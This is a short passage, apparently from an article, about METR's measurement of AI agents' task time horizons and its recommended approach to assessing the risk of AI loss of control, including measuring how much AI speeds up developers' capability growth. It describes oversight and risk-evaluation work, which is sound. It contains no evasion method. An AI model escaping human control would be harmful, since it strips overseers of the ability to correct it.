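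Even with a good projection of time horizons, deciding how dangerous a given horizon is takes judgement. METR expected its tests to overstate what agents could do in practice, since agents that solved hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes working with developers to examine, among other things, how much AI is speeding up their capability growth. That speed-up is much more closely related to the tenfold acceleration METR worries about than the length of a coding task is, but outsiders can measure it only if developers give them access.
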